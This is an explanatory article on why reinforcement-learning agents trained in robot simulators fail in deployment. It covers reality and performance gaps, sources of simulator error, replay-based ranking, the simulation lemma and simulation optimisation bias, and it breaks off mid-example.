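# Why agents trained on biased simulator data fail in deployment, and whether robustness should be built in

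## Simulators, policies and the gap between training and deployment

Sim-to-real transfer means training an agent in a simulator and then running it in the real world. The agent is a program that chooses actions, such as the torques at a robot's joints or the steering of a car. The simulator stands in for the world during training. Given a state and an action, it returns the next state, an observation and a reward. Most of these agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which they try actions and shift towards the behaviour that earned more reward. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) lists walking robots, dexterous robot hands and drones that outrace human champions among the results of sim-to-real transfer. But no simulator copies the world exactly, and an agent that scores well in training may fail once deployed. *The Robot Data Factory* (2026) still ranks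 the mismatch between simulator and world as the central challenge of simulation-based robot learning.

### Why agents learn in simulators

A two-legged robot learning by trial and error typically needs tens of millions of interactions before it walks steadily, according to *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025). On a physical robot, that would take months of continuous running, with parts wearing out and someone standing by to set the robot upright when it falls. In a simulator, falls do no damage and nobody has to reset the robot. The program can also run faster than real time and in many copies at once. Simulators that use graphics processors now run thousands of robots in parallel, and by December 2025 the time needed to train a humanoid to walk had fallen to 15 minutes, according to *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*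 (2025).

Simulated experience is also cheap. *SimWeaver* (2026) describes a system that generates simulated training runs for robots handling deformable objects. The paper puts the cost of one usable trajectory (a recorded run of states and actions) at $0.03, compared with $2.71 on a real robot. The system produces 2,824 usable trajectories a day, compared with 104 from a real robot in an eight-hour shift. These are the developers' own estimates, and they took the real-robot figures from the analysis of an earlier system. The price per trajectory also doesn't reflect whether the trajectory resembles anything a real robot would experience.

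Simulators also supply information that real sensors cannot easily provide. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) lists exact object positions, contact states and physical parameters as examples. Simulators also make experiments repeatable, whereas two runs on a real robot never quite match.

### The decision process

A small example helps with the vocabulary. A robot drives towards a ledge and starts braking 2 m before it. It chooses its speed v, in metres per second, and once it brakes it comes to a stop after

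v² / (2μg) metres,

where μ is the coefficient of friction between wheels and floor and g is 9.81 m/s². (Friction slows the robot at a constant rate μg, which gives the formula.) Its score is v if it stops in time and zero otherwise, so speed pays until the robot goes over the ledge. The simulator has μ = 0.8. The real floor is more slippery and has μ = 0.5.

Researchers describe such problems as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which has these parts:

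- The state s is everything about the world that bears on what happens next. For the robot it includes position, speed and the friction of the floor.
- The action a is what the agent chooses, here the speed v.
- The transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. The stopping formula plays this part for the robot, and leaves nothing to chance.
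- The observation z is what the sensors deliver, with probability O(z | s). The robot can read its speed and its distance from the ledge, but no sensor shows it μ.
- The reward R(s, a) is a number that scores each step.
- The discount γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

If the observations reveal the whole state, the "partially observable" drops away and the model is a plain Markov decision process, or MDP.

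The policy π is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps the agent's observations to actions. Because one observation rarely reveals the whole state, a policy may also use earlier observations and actions. For example, a robot that braked on the same floor a minute earlier could in principle work out the friction from how far it slid.

The return is the total reward over an episode, one run from start to finish:

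G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates the discount with γ = 0.99. A reward of 1 then counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the agent has a mild reason to hurry. The discount also sets how far ahead the agent effectively looks, roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. If each step lasts a tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 corresponds to two seconds, and damage that shows only after a minute barely affects the sum. The expected return of policy π in an environment M, written J(π), is the average of G over the random outcomes possible there. Training in a simulator means searching for the policy with the highest J in that simulator. The braking robot makes one choice and receives one reward, so discounting has no effect and its return is its score.

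### Reality gap, performance gap and loss

Write Mₛ for the simulated environment and Mᵣ for the real one, with the same subscripts on their parts. The reality gap is the difference between Mₛ and Mᵣ, whatever policy runs in them. Aljalbout and colleagues measure it mainly by two averages:

Dynamics gap = E[ D( Tₛ(· | s, a) ‖ Tᵣ(· | s, a) ) ]

Perception gap = E[ D( Oₛ(· | s) ‖ Oᵣ(· | s) ) ]

E stands for the average over situations in the real environment, and D for any measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The mismatch is therefore the difference between what the simulator predicts and what actually happens, averaged over many real situations. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adds differences in actions and rewards to those in transitions and observations. At any given speed, the braking robot needs 1.6 times as much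 distance to stop in reality as in the simulator (0.8 divided by 0.5).

The performance gap belongs to a particular policy. It is the policy's return in simulation minus its return in the real world:

Performance gap(π) = Jₛ(π) − Jᵣ(π)

Liu and colleagues keep the sign of the gap, while Aljalbout and colleagues take its absolute value. The sign is worth keeping for anyone who must approve a release, because it shows whether the policy does worse in deployment than in simulation (a positive gap) or better (a negative gap).

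A simulator can have a large reality gap but a small performance gap. Suppose the braking robot drives at 1 m/s. It stops after about 6 cm in the simulator and about 10 cm on the real floor, and scores 1 in both. The simulator's friction is badly wrong, but the performance gap is zero because the robot stops well before the ledge either way. A faster robot could stop in time in the simulator but go over the ledge on the real floor. The performance gap is also zero when the simulator is wrong only about situations that the policy never enters. Aljalbout and colleagues hold that an exact copy of the world is neither achievable nor necessary for successful transfer. They cite experiments in which a model fitted closely to high-return situations gave better control than one that was equally accurate everywhere.

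The performance gap also depends on where the policy runs. *PolySim* (2025) reports a test in which a simulated humanoid had to reproduce a recorded movement. A policy trained in Isaac Gym with randomly varied physical parameters succeeded in every run in Genesis but in only 10% of runs in MuJoCo, although all three simulators approximate the same physics. A developer who tested the policy only in Genesis would have seen no failures.

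A third quantity compares the policy with what was possible. Let π⋆ be the best policy available in the real world. Then

Loss(π) = Jᵣ(π⋆) − Jᵣ(π)

which is never negative. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, use this measure, and so do Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*. It catches what the performance gap misses. A robot that never moves scores zero in the simulator and zero on the floor: its transfer is perfect and it is useless. Aljalbout and colleagues write the aim of sim-to-real work as minimising the performance gap, and taken literally that aim would accept the motionless robot. The loss has a practical drawback, though. Computing it requires the return of the best real-world policy, which outside textbook cases nobody knows, whereas trials in both environments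 are enough to estimate the performance gap. So the loss appears mostly in theorems and the performance gap mostly in test reports.

Researchers use "sim-to-real gap" for all three of these. Chen and colleagues use it in the same introduction for both the loss and the mismatch between environments, while Liu and colleagues use it for the performance gap. A claim that a method "closes the gap" is hard to interpret without knowing which of the three is meant.

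### Three sources of experience, and how each goes wrong

The oldest source is the hand-written simulator, in which people write down the laws of motion and fill in the numbers. Shi's lecture slides, *Sim2Real Robot Learning*, divide its errors into two kinds. In a parametric mismatch, the equation is right but a number in it is wrong, as with the braking robot's friction. In a non-parametric mismatch, the simulator leaves out an effect, such as the complex airflow around a drone or the behaviour of tyres on rough ground, and no choice of numbers can correct the omission. Training can make either kind worse than its size suggests, because the search for the highest simulated return favours any policy that benefits from an error. Aljalbout and colleagues warn of policies that do very well in simulation by exploiting its inaccuracies.

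Logged records are the second source. Learning from previously collected data, without further interaction, is called offline reinforcement learning, and *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) is a standard tutorial on it. If the records come from the real system and are sound, they reflect its actual physics, but their contents depend on who was acting at the time. *Revisiting Generative Policies* (2024) notes that the policy behind the records is often a poor one, and that the agent cannot collect new data to correct its mistakes. If a cautious operator never took the braking robot above 2 m/s, the records would contain only safe stops and would not show the speed at which the robot tips over. Such records lack coverage, which is the extent to which training data contain the states and actions that the deployed policy will visit.

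The third source, the world model, is a simulator learned from data, usually a neural network that predicts what follows an action. Developers typically fit it to trajectories from some exploratory policy, as *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Causal Structured World Models* (2022) describes, so it has the same gaps as those trajectories. A world model fitted to the cautious operator's records will still predict what happens at 6 m/s, but nothing marks that prediction as a guess. Some methods therefore estimate how reliable the model is and restrain the agent where confidence is low.

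Many current systems collect a few real demonstrations and use a simulator to generate thousands of variations on them. *Robots Need More than VLA and World Models* (2026) treats it as an open question whether these variations preserve the details that matter for control, such as contact, friction and how things fail.

### Random error and bias

More data reduces one kind of error, called random error. Suppose an engineer measures the floor's friction by letting the robot skid and recording the distance. Each result is a little too high or too low. If the results scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average of 100 tests is typically off by 0.01, and the average of 10,000 by 0.001. The error in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of tests.

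Now suppose that the engineer ran the tests in a dry workshop, where μ really is 0.8, and that the robot will work on the floor where it is 0.5. The expected squared error of the average over n tests is

bias² + σ²/n

where σ is the standard deviation of a single test. The second term vanishes as n grows. The first stays at 0.3², however many tests the engineer runs. Worse, the results agree with one another more and more closely, so the wrong value looks better established with every test. Biased data in this sense err in a consistent direction or leave out part of what the agent will meet.

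People can easily mistake quantity for coverage in simulated data because simulators produce so much of it. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* gives the example of InternData-A1, a simulated robot dataset in which many trajectories keep their actions within one small region of space. A million more trajectories like these would add little to the dataset's coverage.

The same distinction appears in theoretical work. Fickinger and colleagues prove that a method for fitting a simulator's parameters to records from the real system converges on the true values, given enough records. Their proof assumes that some setting of the parameters reproduces the real world exactly, and that the settings can be distinguished using the records. If the real floor has a wet patch that the braking formula ignores, the first assumption fails. With more records, the fit will then settle very precisely on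 a compromise value of μ that is wrong both on the patch and off it.

### Learned and built-in robustness

Some error will remain after every correction, and an agent can come to tolerate it in two ways. A policy acquires learned robustness from varied training, as when the robot practises on many floors. Built-in robustness comes from a designed part or constraint, such as a speed limit calculated for the most slippery floor the robot could meet, and it holds under stated assumptions whatever the training data were. The question is how much robustness varied data can supply and how much engineers must design in.

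## Listing where the simulator differs from the world

Engineers need a list of a simulator's errors before they can correct them or train a policy to tolerate them. In their survey, Aljalbout and colleagues sort the causes of the reality gap into four groups: dynamics, perception, actuation and control, and system design. They pair most causes with a symptom on the real machine, which is useful because an engineer usually sees the symptom first, and one symptom can have several causes. For example, a leg that swings too slowly may have a stiff joint, a weak battery or a motor that responds late.

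### Dynamics

Contact between surfaces is a major source of error. Real materials deform under pressure, friction changes with sliding speed, and a surface may stick at one moment and slip at the next. Simulators use simpler rules to save computing time. For example, many replace the friction cone with a pyramid, because flat sides make the calculation easier. The cone represents the forces a surface can bear before it slips. When pressed with force N, the surface can resist a sideways push of up to μN in any direction. A four-sided pyramid that fits inside the cone allows the full μN along two axes but only 71% of it along the diagonals, so a simulated object slips more easily in some directions than in others. Errors in the contact model cause grasps that held in simulation to slip or wobble on the real robot.

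Most simulators also treat the robot's parts as rigid. Real links bend and vibrate under load, and joints have backlash, play between the gears that lets the motor turn before the joint follows. If a forearm half a metre long tilts by one degree under a heavy object, the hand ends up almost 9 mm from where the joint sensors place it. A robot fitting a peg into a hole would miss, and it would miss by more with a heavier object.

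Simulators rarely model batteries. A battery's voltage falls under heavy load and varies with temperature and age. Lower voltage reduces the torque available at the joints, so a movement that needs rapid acceleration may be weaker than in training. Miller, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot*, saw a related effect in running policies they trained for Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot. In a run at 4 m/s, the real robot's legs swung forward more slowly than in simulation. The researchers traced this to limits on power distribution that their simulator left out. The problem remained after they had tuned the simulated joints to match the real ones.

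Some errors arise because a simulator advances time in small steps and approximates what happens within each one. The simplest scheme, Euler's method, assumes that speed stays constant during a step. With steps of a hundredth of a second, it puts an object that has fallen for one second about 5 cm too high. Halving the step halves the error but doubles the computation. Over a long task, errors like this can add up.

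### Perception

Simulated sensor readings usually have too little noise or the wrong kind. Many simulators add independent Gaussian (bell-shaped) noise of fixed width to each reading. Real noise often depends on distance, motion, temperature or the surface in view, and an error in one reading tends to persist into the next.

That persistence matters to any policy that has learned to average its recent readings. Suppose each reading of an object's position is typically off by 1 cm. If the errors are independent, the average of 25 readings is typically off by 0.2 cm. If consecutive errors have a correlation of 0.9, and the correlation fades as readings get further apart, the average is typically off by 0.7 cm. A policy trained on independent noise would therefore rely far too much on its average when using the real sensor, and could move the hand smoothly to the wrong place.

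Many simulators leave out the faults of real cameras and depth sensors. Depth readings often go missing at the edges of objects, and strong ambient light can disturb them everywhere. Lenses can distort images, and some cameras produce skewed images when they move. A robot trained without these faults may fail to recognise an object in deployment that it handled without trouble in training.

How much this matters depends on the robot. Miller and colleagues measured the noise in Spot's estimates of its own motion and added a Gaussian version of it to the simulator. Their policies, which did not use cameras, transferred well without the added noise, but adding it made them more robust.

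### Actuation and control

A policy usually controls a motor through several intermediate steps. It may output a target angle for a joint, which a low-level controller converts into a torque, and the motor's electronics convert the torque into a current. Most simulators skip much of this chain and deliver the requested torque immediately.

Real motors lag behind their commands. If a motor approaches a new torque with a time constant of 20 ms, it has made only 63% of the change when a policy that issues 50 commands a second sends the next one. At high speed the robot may overshoot, correct too late and begin to oscillate. Many motors also have a dead zone, a range of small commands that produce no movement. When a policy tries to hold a joint in place, its first small correction may fall in this range. The error then grows until the command leaves the dead zone and the joint jumps, which appears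 as jitter.

Filters in the robot's control software can alter commands too. In *On the Role of the Action Space in Robot Manipulation Learning*, Aljalbout, Frank and colleagues (2023) trained more than 250 policies to reach for targets and push a box with a seven-jointed arm. They compared 13 kinds of command, such as joint positions, joint velocities and torques. For every kind except torque, the real arm had a filter that smoothed the commands and a limiter that blocked sudden changes. The simulator had neither. When they added the limiter to the simulator, learning became much worse. They attribute this to the limiter breaking the Markov assumption, since the next state then depends on earlier commands as well as on the current state and action.

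### System design

Commands take time to travel, and some never arrive. Miller and colleagues timed messages to Spot's motors and added a delay of 5 ms to the simulator. At its eventual top speed of 5.2 m/s, Spot covers 2.6 cm in that time. A fixed delay is fairly easy to simulate. Lost messages are harder, because many robots slow to a stop when no commands arrive for a long time, so the policy's actions suddenly stop having their usual effect. Virtual walls, which stop an arm at the edge of a permitted area, cause a similar problem if they were absent from training.

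The training task may also depend on information or actions that are unavailable outside the simulator. For example, a reward can penalise the exact force of every collision, although the real robot has no sensor to measure it. This is harmless in itself if only the training algorithm uses the reward. It causes problems if the controller needs the reward while running, as some planning methods do, or if engineers compare a simulated score with a real-world score that they had to calculate differently.

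Simulators also differ from the world in how they reset. A simulator can begin an episode with an object in mid-air at a chosen speed, or put a box back in exactly the right place. On the real arm, Aljalbout, Frank and colleagues usually started each pushing run wherever the last one had left the box. A policy trained from convenient starting positions may do worse from the positions its own mistakes create.

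The survey by Aljalbout and colleagues includes further causes that belong on the list:

| Cause | Group | Likely symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong values for mass, inertia or friction | Dynamics | The robot overshoots or stops short |
| Wear and heat | Dynamics | Performance drifts over weeks, or vibration appears |
| Simplified shapes of objects and terrain | Dynamics | Collisions with details missing from the simulator |
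| Simplified collision detection | Perception | Wrong forces or failed grasps in fine handling |
| Control loops running at different rates | System design | Instability in a policy that was steady in simulation |

### Why walking transfers better than hammering

Some tasks expose a robot to far more of these errors than others. Kai Williams reported in the online publication Understanding AI in September 2026 that basically every company making humanoid robots teaches them to walk by reinforcement learning in simulation. One of these companies, Figure, said that its simulator-trained policy also walked on the physical robot. In a later Understanding AI article, the robotics executive Brian Machado says "the floor doesn't do anything" to explain how walking differs from hammering a nail.

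A floor hardly moves when a robot steps on it, so the simulator mainly needs its shape and friction, but a hammer moves whenever the fingers push it. Friction determines whether the handle turns in the hand, and any turn changes where the fingers touch it, which in turn changes the friction forces. When the head strikes the nail, the shock travels back into the grip. A simulation error at any of these stages carries over into the next.

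Simulations of walking have errors too, as the work on Spot shows. But most of the errors listed there, such as those in command delay, joint friction and torque limits, concerned the robot itself, so engineers can measure these properties on one machine and reuse the results on many floors, whereas each new tool brings a new weight and new contacts.

Cloth is even harder to simulate. Six numbers give the position and orientation of a rigid object, but a towel represented as a grid of 50 by 50 points needs 7,500 coordinates, along with values for how the fabric stretches, bends and rubs against itself. Liquids split, merge and splash, and small differences at the start can grow quickly. People are the hardest to simulate, because their behaviour depends on context and on what the robot does. Simulators usually replace them with figures that follow set paths or react in simple ways, and a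 policy may learn to exploit those patterns. Simulated users create the same problem for language-model agents.

The hammering example needs care because its source, *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations* (Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues, 2017), did not test transfer to the real world. The study trained a simulated five-fingered hand to pick up a hammer and drive a nail fully into a board. With a reward only for finishing the job, the hand never succeeded and so learned nothing. With hand-tuned rewards for intermediate steps, it reached a 90% success rate after the equivalent of 50 hours of robot time, but its grip looked unnatural. Adding 25 human demonstrations, recorded in virtual reality, cut the time to 6.1 hours and produced more human-like movements.

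Williams attributes the awkward grip partly to the simulator's imperfect friction. Rajeswaran and colleagues blame the difficulty of turning human know-how into a reward function. Their comparison supports this explanation, because the policies trained with demonstrations moved more naturally in the same simulator, with the same friction model. They never ran the policies on a real hand, so the study cannot show that the awkward grip would have failed there.

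*EigenDEXplore* (October 2026) provides better evidence about friction, from real tests of hammering and three other tool tasks. A policy trained in simulation with an ordinary method often wedged the tool between the pad of the middle finger and the backs of the fingers on either side. It could sometimes complete the movement with this grip, but the backs of the fingers had little friction, so the tool tended to slip.

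In *SimToolReal*, Kedia, Lum and colleagues (2026) trained a single policy on simulated tool-like shapes, and it could pick up and swing real hammers that were not in its training data. They scored the policy by how many positions along a demonstrated path the tool reached to within 2 cm, not by how many nails it drove. The researchers say that the method does not guarantee that the robot finishes the job, especially where forces are high. The policy also did worse with a 331 g mallet than with a 36 g claw hammer.

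The range of tasks that policies can learn in simulation and perform in the real world is growing, though unevenly. *Mana* (2026) reports that policies trained only on simulated data used tongs, pliers, syringes and clothespins with a real robot hand. *DexSim2Real* (2026), a preprint, gives tool-use success rates of 57.8% in simulation and 28.4% on the real robot for a policy trained on randomly varied simulators. Its own method had a smaller gap, with rates of 77.2% and 67.8%. Williams describes work at the Allen Institute for AI in which researchers restricted simulated training to rigid and jointed objects and left insertion, cloth, rope, food and fluids as open problems.

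### Ranking the differences by replay

Nobody can correct every entry on the list, so the engineer needs to know which ones matter most. Replay offers a cheap first ranking. The engineer records the actions and states of a real run, starts the simulator in the same state and feeds it the same actions. The policy plays no part and cannot correct anything along the way, which engineers call running open loop. The replay error is the mean squared difference between the two sequences of states:

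E = (1/T) Σₜ ‖sₜ(simulated) − sₜ(real)‖²

where T is the number of recorded time steps. The engineer then changes one simulator parameter at a time, within its plausible range, and sees how far the error moves.

Take the braking robot, whose simulator has μ = 0.8 while the real floor has μ = 0.5. Suppose that the real brakes also take 0.1 s to respond, which the simulator ignores, and that the robot may weigh 12 kg instead of the 10 kg entered. The robot brakes from 3 m/s, and the engineer logs how far it has travelled, in metres, at four moments after the brake command:

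| | 0.2 s | 0.4 s | 0.6 s | 0.8 s | Replay error (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robot | 0.576 | 0.979 | 1.187 | 1.217 | |
| Simulator as built | 0.443 | 0.573 | 0.573 | 0.573 | 0.24 |
| Friction changed to 0.5 | 0.502 | 0.808 | 0.917 | 0.917 | 0.049 |
| Delay changed to 0.1 s | 0.561 | 0.847 | 0.873 | 0.873 | 0.059 |
| Mass changed to 12 kg | 0.443 | 0.573 | 0.573 | 0.573 | 0.24 |

Friction and delay have the largest effects, and the two are almost equal. Mass has no effect because it cancels out of the braking formula, so the engineer can leave it unchanged for this task. The results depend on the range chosen for each parameter. Changing every parameter by 10% would have missed the delay entirely, since 10% of zero is zero. If the state mixes units, such as angles and speeds, the engineer has to scale them first, or the quantity with the largest numbers will dominate the sum.

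Changing one parameter at a time can mislead when two errors compensate for each other. With no delay and a friction of 0.377, the replay error falls to 0.003, much lower than with the correct friction and no delay. But the match holds only near 3 m/s. At 1 m/s the real robot needs 20 cm to stop, while this simulator predicts 14 cm. Recordings at several speeds would expose the mistake. Correcting the parameters together takes more real measurements than a first ranking.

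Roboticists have used such comparisons for years. *Quantifying the Reality Gap in Robotic Manipulation Tasks* (Collins, Howard and Leitner, 2018) compared several simulators with motion-capture records of a real arm. *Benchmarking Simulated Robotic Manipulation through a Real World Dataset* (2019) provided shared recordings and metrics and applied them to two common simulators.

### What replay misses

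Long replays drift because once the simulated robot is slightly out of place, each later action starts from the wrong state, and a small early error can dominate the rest of the replay. Restarting the simulator from the recorded state at every step avoids this, but only if the sensors captured the whole state. Miller and colleagues point out that Spot's onboard sensors don't directly measure the body height needed to reconstruct which feet are touching the ground, so they compared the overall distributions of simulated and real movements instead.

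Contact makes the problem worse. *R2S-Eval* (2026) reports that a slight error in an object's starting position can change the moment the gripper touches it, so that a run that succeeded in reality fails in the simulator. Its system therefore tries up to eight nearby starting positions and stops when one succeeds. This helps reproduce a known success, but an engineer who kept only the successful replay would underestimate the simulator's error.

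A low replay error also doesn't mean that a policy will transfer. Aljalbout, Frank and colleagues measured the average difference in joint angle for the reaching task. Policies that commanded joint positions directly had an error of 0.22 radians and reached 6% of their targets on the real arm. Policies that commanded changes from the current position had about twice the error, 0.45 radians, but reached 86%. Both kinds had reached every target in simulation. The direct commands constantly broke the arm's motion limits and set off the limiter that the simulator lacked. The relative commands probably did better because the live policy could use the arm's actual position to correct errors, which build up in a replay without that feedback. Replay error measures part of the reality gap and success rates reflect the performance gap, so engineers have to check separately whether simulated scores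 predict real ones.

Replay also misses whole groups of differences on the list. Because the actions are already fixed, neither sensor noise nor a badly chosen reward can change them. Replay also covers only the states that the robot visited during the recording. To find the remaining differences, engineers can sort failures on the real machine by cause. Kedia and colleagues did this over 120 trials with real tools. The camera system losing track of the tool accounted for 43.7% of failures, dropped tools for 34.5%, incomplete turns in the hand for 18.2%, and failed grasps for 3.6%. The most common cause was a perception problem, which replaying the robot's recorded actions would not have found.

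## Working out how simulator errors grow into failures

Simulator errors can cause a deployment to fail by accumulating or by being exploited during training. Errors accumulate when small mistakes in each predicted step carry over into the next, so the simulated robot diverges from the real one during an episode. This can happen with any policy, even one that wasn't trained in the simulator. Errors are exploited when training searches many policies for a high score and selects one that scores well only because the simulator is wrong. More searching can make this worse.

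### The simulation lemma

The standard result on how simulator errors accumulate is the simulation lemma, from Kearns and Singh's *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002). Their agent builds a model of an unknown environment from experience, and they needed to know how accurate that model must be for its predicted returns to be close to the real ones. Their version limits the error in each individual transition probability. The derivation here follows a later, simpler version, which Lobel and Parr prove in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024).

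The same policy runs in the simulator and in the real environment, and every reward lies between 0 and R. In every state, the simulated reward is within e of the real one. The simulated and real distributions of next states differ by at most p in total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. With p = 0.01, if a robot in a given state never falls at the next step in the simulator, it has at most a 1% chance of falling at that step in reality.

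Let V(s) be the policy's expected return from state s in the real world, and V̂(s) its expected return from the same state in the simulator. Each consists of the reward now plus the discounted return from the next state:

V(s) = r(s) + γ Eᵣ[V(s′)]

V̂(s) = r̂(s) + γ Eₛ[V̂(s′)]

Eᵣ averages over the real next states and Eₛ over the simulated ones. Subtract one equation from the other, then add and subtract γEₛ[V(s′)]:

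V(s) − V̂(s) = (r(s) − r̂(s)) + γ(Eᵣ[V(s′)] − Eₛ[V(s′)]) + γEₛ[V(s′) − V̂(s′)]

Call D the largest absolute difference between V and V̂ in any state. The pieces on the right have these limits:

- r(s) − r̂(s) is at most e, by assumption.
- γ(Eᵣ[V(s′)] − Eₛ[V(s′)]) is at most γpR/(1−γ). Both averages are of the same function V, and the simulator misplaces at most a share p of the probability. No return is below 0 or above R + γR + γ²R + … = R/(1−γ), so moving that share changes the average by at most pR/(1−γ).
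- γEₛ[V(s′) − V̂(s′)] is at most γD, because V and V̂ never differ by more than D.

Together they give D ≤ e + γpR/(1−γ) + γD. Moving γD to the left and dividing by 1−γ gives the lemma:

D ≤ e/(1−γ) + γpR/(1−γ)²

A reward error counts once for each of the roughly 1/(1−γ) steps that the agent looks ahead. A transition error can do more damage because it puts the robot in the wrong state, which may reduce the reward at every later step. This is why 1/(1−γ) is squared for transition errors. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also concludes from the lemma that reward errors are less serious than transition errors.

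### What a worst-case bound shows

If γ = 0.99, R = 1, e = 0 and p = 0.01, the bound is 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.01² = 99, while returns range from 0 to 100. The bound therefore guarantees almost nothing, even though the simulator places 99% of the probability correctly at every step.

Lobel and Parr show that about half of this figure comes from the method of proof. The derivation charges for a new error of p at every step, even on probability that has already gone astray. A finite version of this reasoning in *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) limits the difference between the two distributions after H steps to Hp, or to 1 if Hp is larger. With p = 0.01, they could disagree completely after 100 steps. Lobel and Parr instead track how much of the two distributions still overlaps. Each step keeps at least a share 1−p of the previous overlap, so at least 37% remains after 100 steps. With e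 = 0 and R = 1, they obtain

D ≤ 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−p))

which is 49.7 in the example. No smaller bound can hold for every case, because they construct one that reaches it. In robot terms, a simulated walker earns 1 per step and never falls. The real walker has a 1% chance of falling at each step and cannot get up. Its return is 100 in the simulator and 50.3 in reality.

If the real walker can instead get up again, losing ten steps of reward after each fall, the real return rises to about 91, even though the simulator's error at each step is still 1%. The bound is the same for both walkers because it allows for the worst outcome that could follow an error.

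Feedback also affects how small deviations grow. Suppose a robot is driving along a line, and its simulator gets the sideways movement wrong by 1 mm at every step, always in the same direction. If nothing corrects the error, the simulated and real positions are 10 cm apart after 100 steps. If the real robot measures its position and removes a fifth of the deviation at each step, the difference levels off at 5 mm. In an unstable system, such as a robot starting to tip over, existing deviations grow. If each one grows by 5% per step, the same 1 mm errors add up to 2.6 m after 100 steps.

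An exact formula explains why real losses are usually smaller than the bound. Jamieson, in lecture slides for a course on reinforcement learning, gives one for the case where the rewards are equal. It amounts to applying the equation for V(s) − V̂(s) again and again instead of limiting each piece:

V(s₀) − V̂(s₀) = Σₜ γᵗ⁺¹ Eₛ[ Eᵣ[V(s′)] − Eₛ[V(s′)] ]

The outer average is over the states the policy reaches after t steps in the simulator. An error adds to this sum only if the policy reaches the state where the error occurs and the wrong next state is better or worse than the right one. Errors of opposite sign also cancel. The bound assumes that every step has the largest possible error and that every error does as much harm as possible.

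The lemma does give a guarantee if p is small enough. According to Lobel and Parr's formula, p must be about 0.0001 to guarantee a return within 1 point on the 100-point scale. But p must hold in every state, and engineers can't measure it in states that the real robot has not visited. Total variation also exaggerates small errors when a machine's movements are nearly deterministic. If the simulator has the robot stopping at exactly 1.000 m and it really stops at 1.001 m, the two outcomes don't overlap, so p is 1 and the bound is useless even though the error is a millimetre. Other bounds use the distance between the simulated and real states, which suits robots better.

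The formula is more useful as a guide to what makes errors grow. Shortening the horizon by lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 reduces the original bound from 99 on a scale of 100 to 0.9 on a scale of 10. *Rapidly Adapting Policies to the Real World via Simulation-Guided Fine-Tuning* (Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2025) used shorter horizons on a real robot arm. Policies transferred directly from simulation failed at all five tasks, which included hammering and insertion. During further training on the real arm, the system planned only a short way ahead and used values learned in simulation to evaluate the state it would reach. This limits how much errors accumulate while still taking later events into account.

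World models are especially prone to accumulation, because each prediction becomes the input for the next. (A policy that imitates recorded behaviour has a related problem, since its own mistakes take it to states missing from the records.) Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, measured this in world models of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. He compared a published model with one that he had trained on 6 million steps from a physics simulator, and tested both on new data from that simulator. His figures are average errors in standard deviations:

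| Steps predicted | Published model | Singh's model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.122 | 0.101 |
| 8 | 0.149 | 0.152 |
| 100 | 0.354 | 0.393 |
| 368 | 0.718 | 5.878 |

An engineer who checked only the error at the next time step would have chosen Singh's model over the published one. But after 368 time steps, or 7.4 seconds of walking, the error of Singh's model was eight times as large.

### Why the best simulated score is too high

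The simulation lemma compares one fixed policy's return in the simulator with its return in the real world. Lobel and Parr show that a policy trained in the simulator can lose at most 2D relative to the best real-world policy. The simulator may score the best policy up to D too low and another policy up to D too high, so training can choose the worse one.

Choosing the policy that scores best in simulation also makes its score misleading. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this the simulation optimisation bias. In their setting, the engineer does not know the real machine's parameters, such as its friction, and so draws n sets of plausible values at random, each defining a simulator. Ĵ(π) is the average return of policy π in these n simulators, and J(π) is its average return over all the simulators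 that could have been drawn. For any policy chosen before the draw, Ĵ(π) may be too high or too low, but it equals J(π) on average: E[Ĵ(π)] = J(π).

The winning score is at least as high as the score of any particular policy π, so

max Ĵ ≥ Ĵ(π)

Averaging both sides over the random draws gives E[max Ĵ] ≥ J(π). This is true of every policy, and so of the one with the highest J:

E[max Ĵ] ≥ max J

This is Jensen's inequality, that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average, applied to the maximum. The simulation optimisation bias is E[max Ĵ] − max J, which is never negative. It is zero only if a policy with the highest true return also scores highest in practically every draw. The true return of the highest-scoring policy cannot exceed max J, so its score is too high by at least the bias on average.

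For example, suppose ten policies are equally good and each score contains independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each score is right on average, but the highest of the ten is too high by about 1.54 on average, and the highest of 100 would be too high by about 2.5. In this example, testing more policies tends to raise the winning score without improving the true return.

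The noise can also change which policy wins. Suppose policy A has a true return of 5 and the simulator scores it exactly, while policy B has a true return of 4 and its score varies around that with a standard deviation of 2. B wins 31% of the time, and whenever it does, its score is more than 1 too high. So the search tends to pick policies whose scores the simulator gets badly wrong. Koos and colleagues proposed in 2010 that the best solutions in simulation often rely on effects that the simulator reproduces poorly, according to *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* by Muratore, Ramos and colleagues.

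Muratore and colleagues prove that the bias does not increase, on average, as the number of simulators grows. An engineer can also score the winner again in freshly drawn simulators, which removes the part of the overestimate that came from luck. Neither adding simulators nor rescoring the winner helps with a fault that every simulator shares. If they all leave out the same airflow or motor delay, J itself is an inaccurate measure of real-world performance.

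### The braking robot at its limit

The braking robot shows what the search does with a systematic error. The best speed in the simulator, where μ = 0.8, is the one that uses all 2 m before the ledge:

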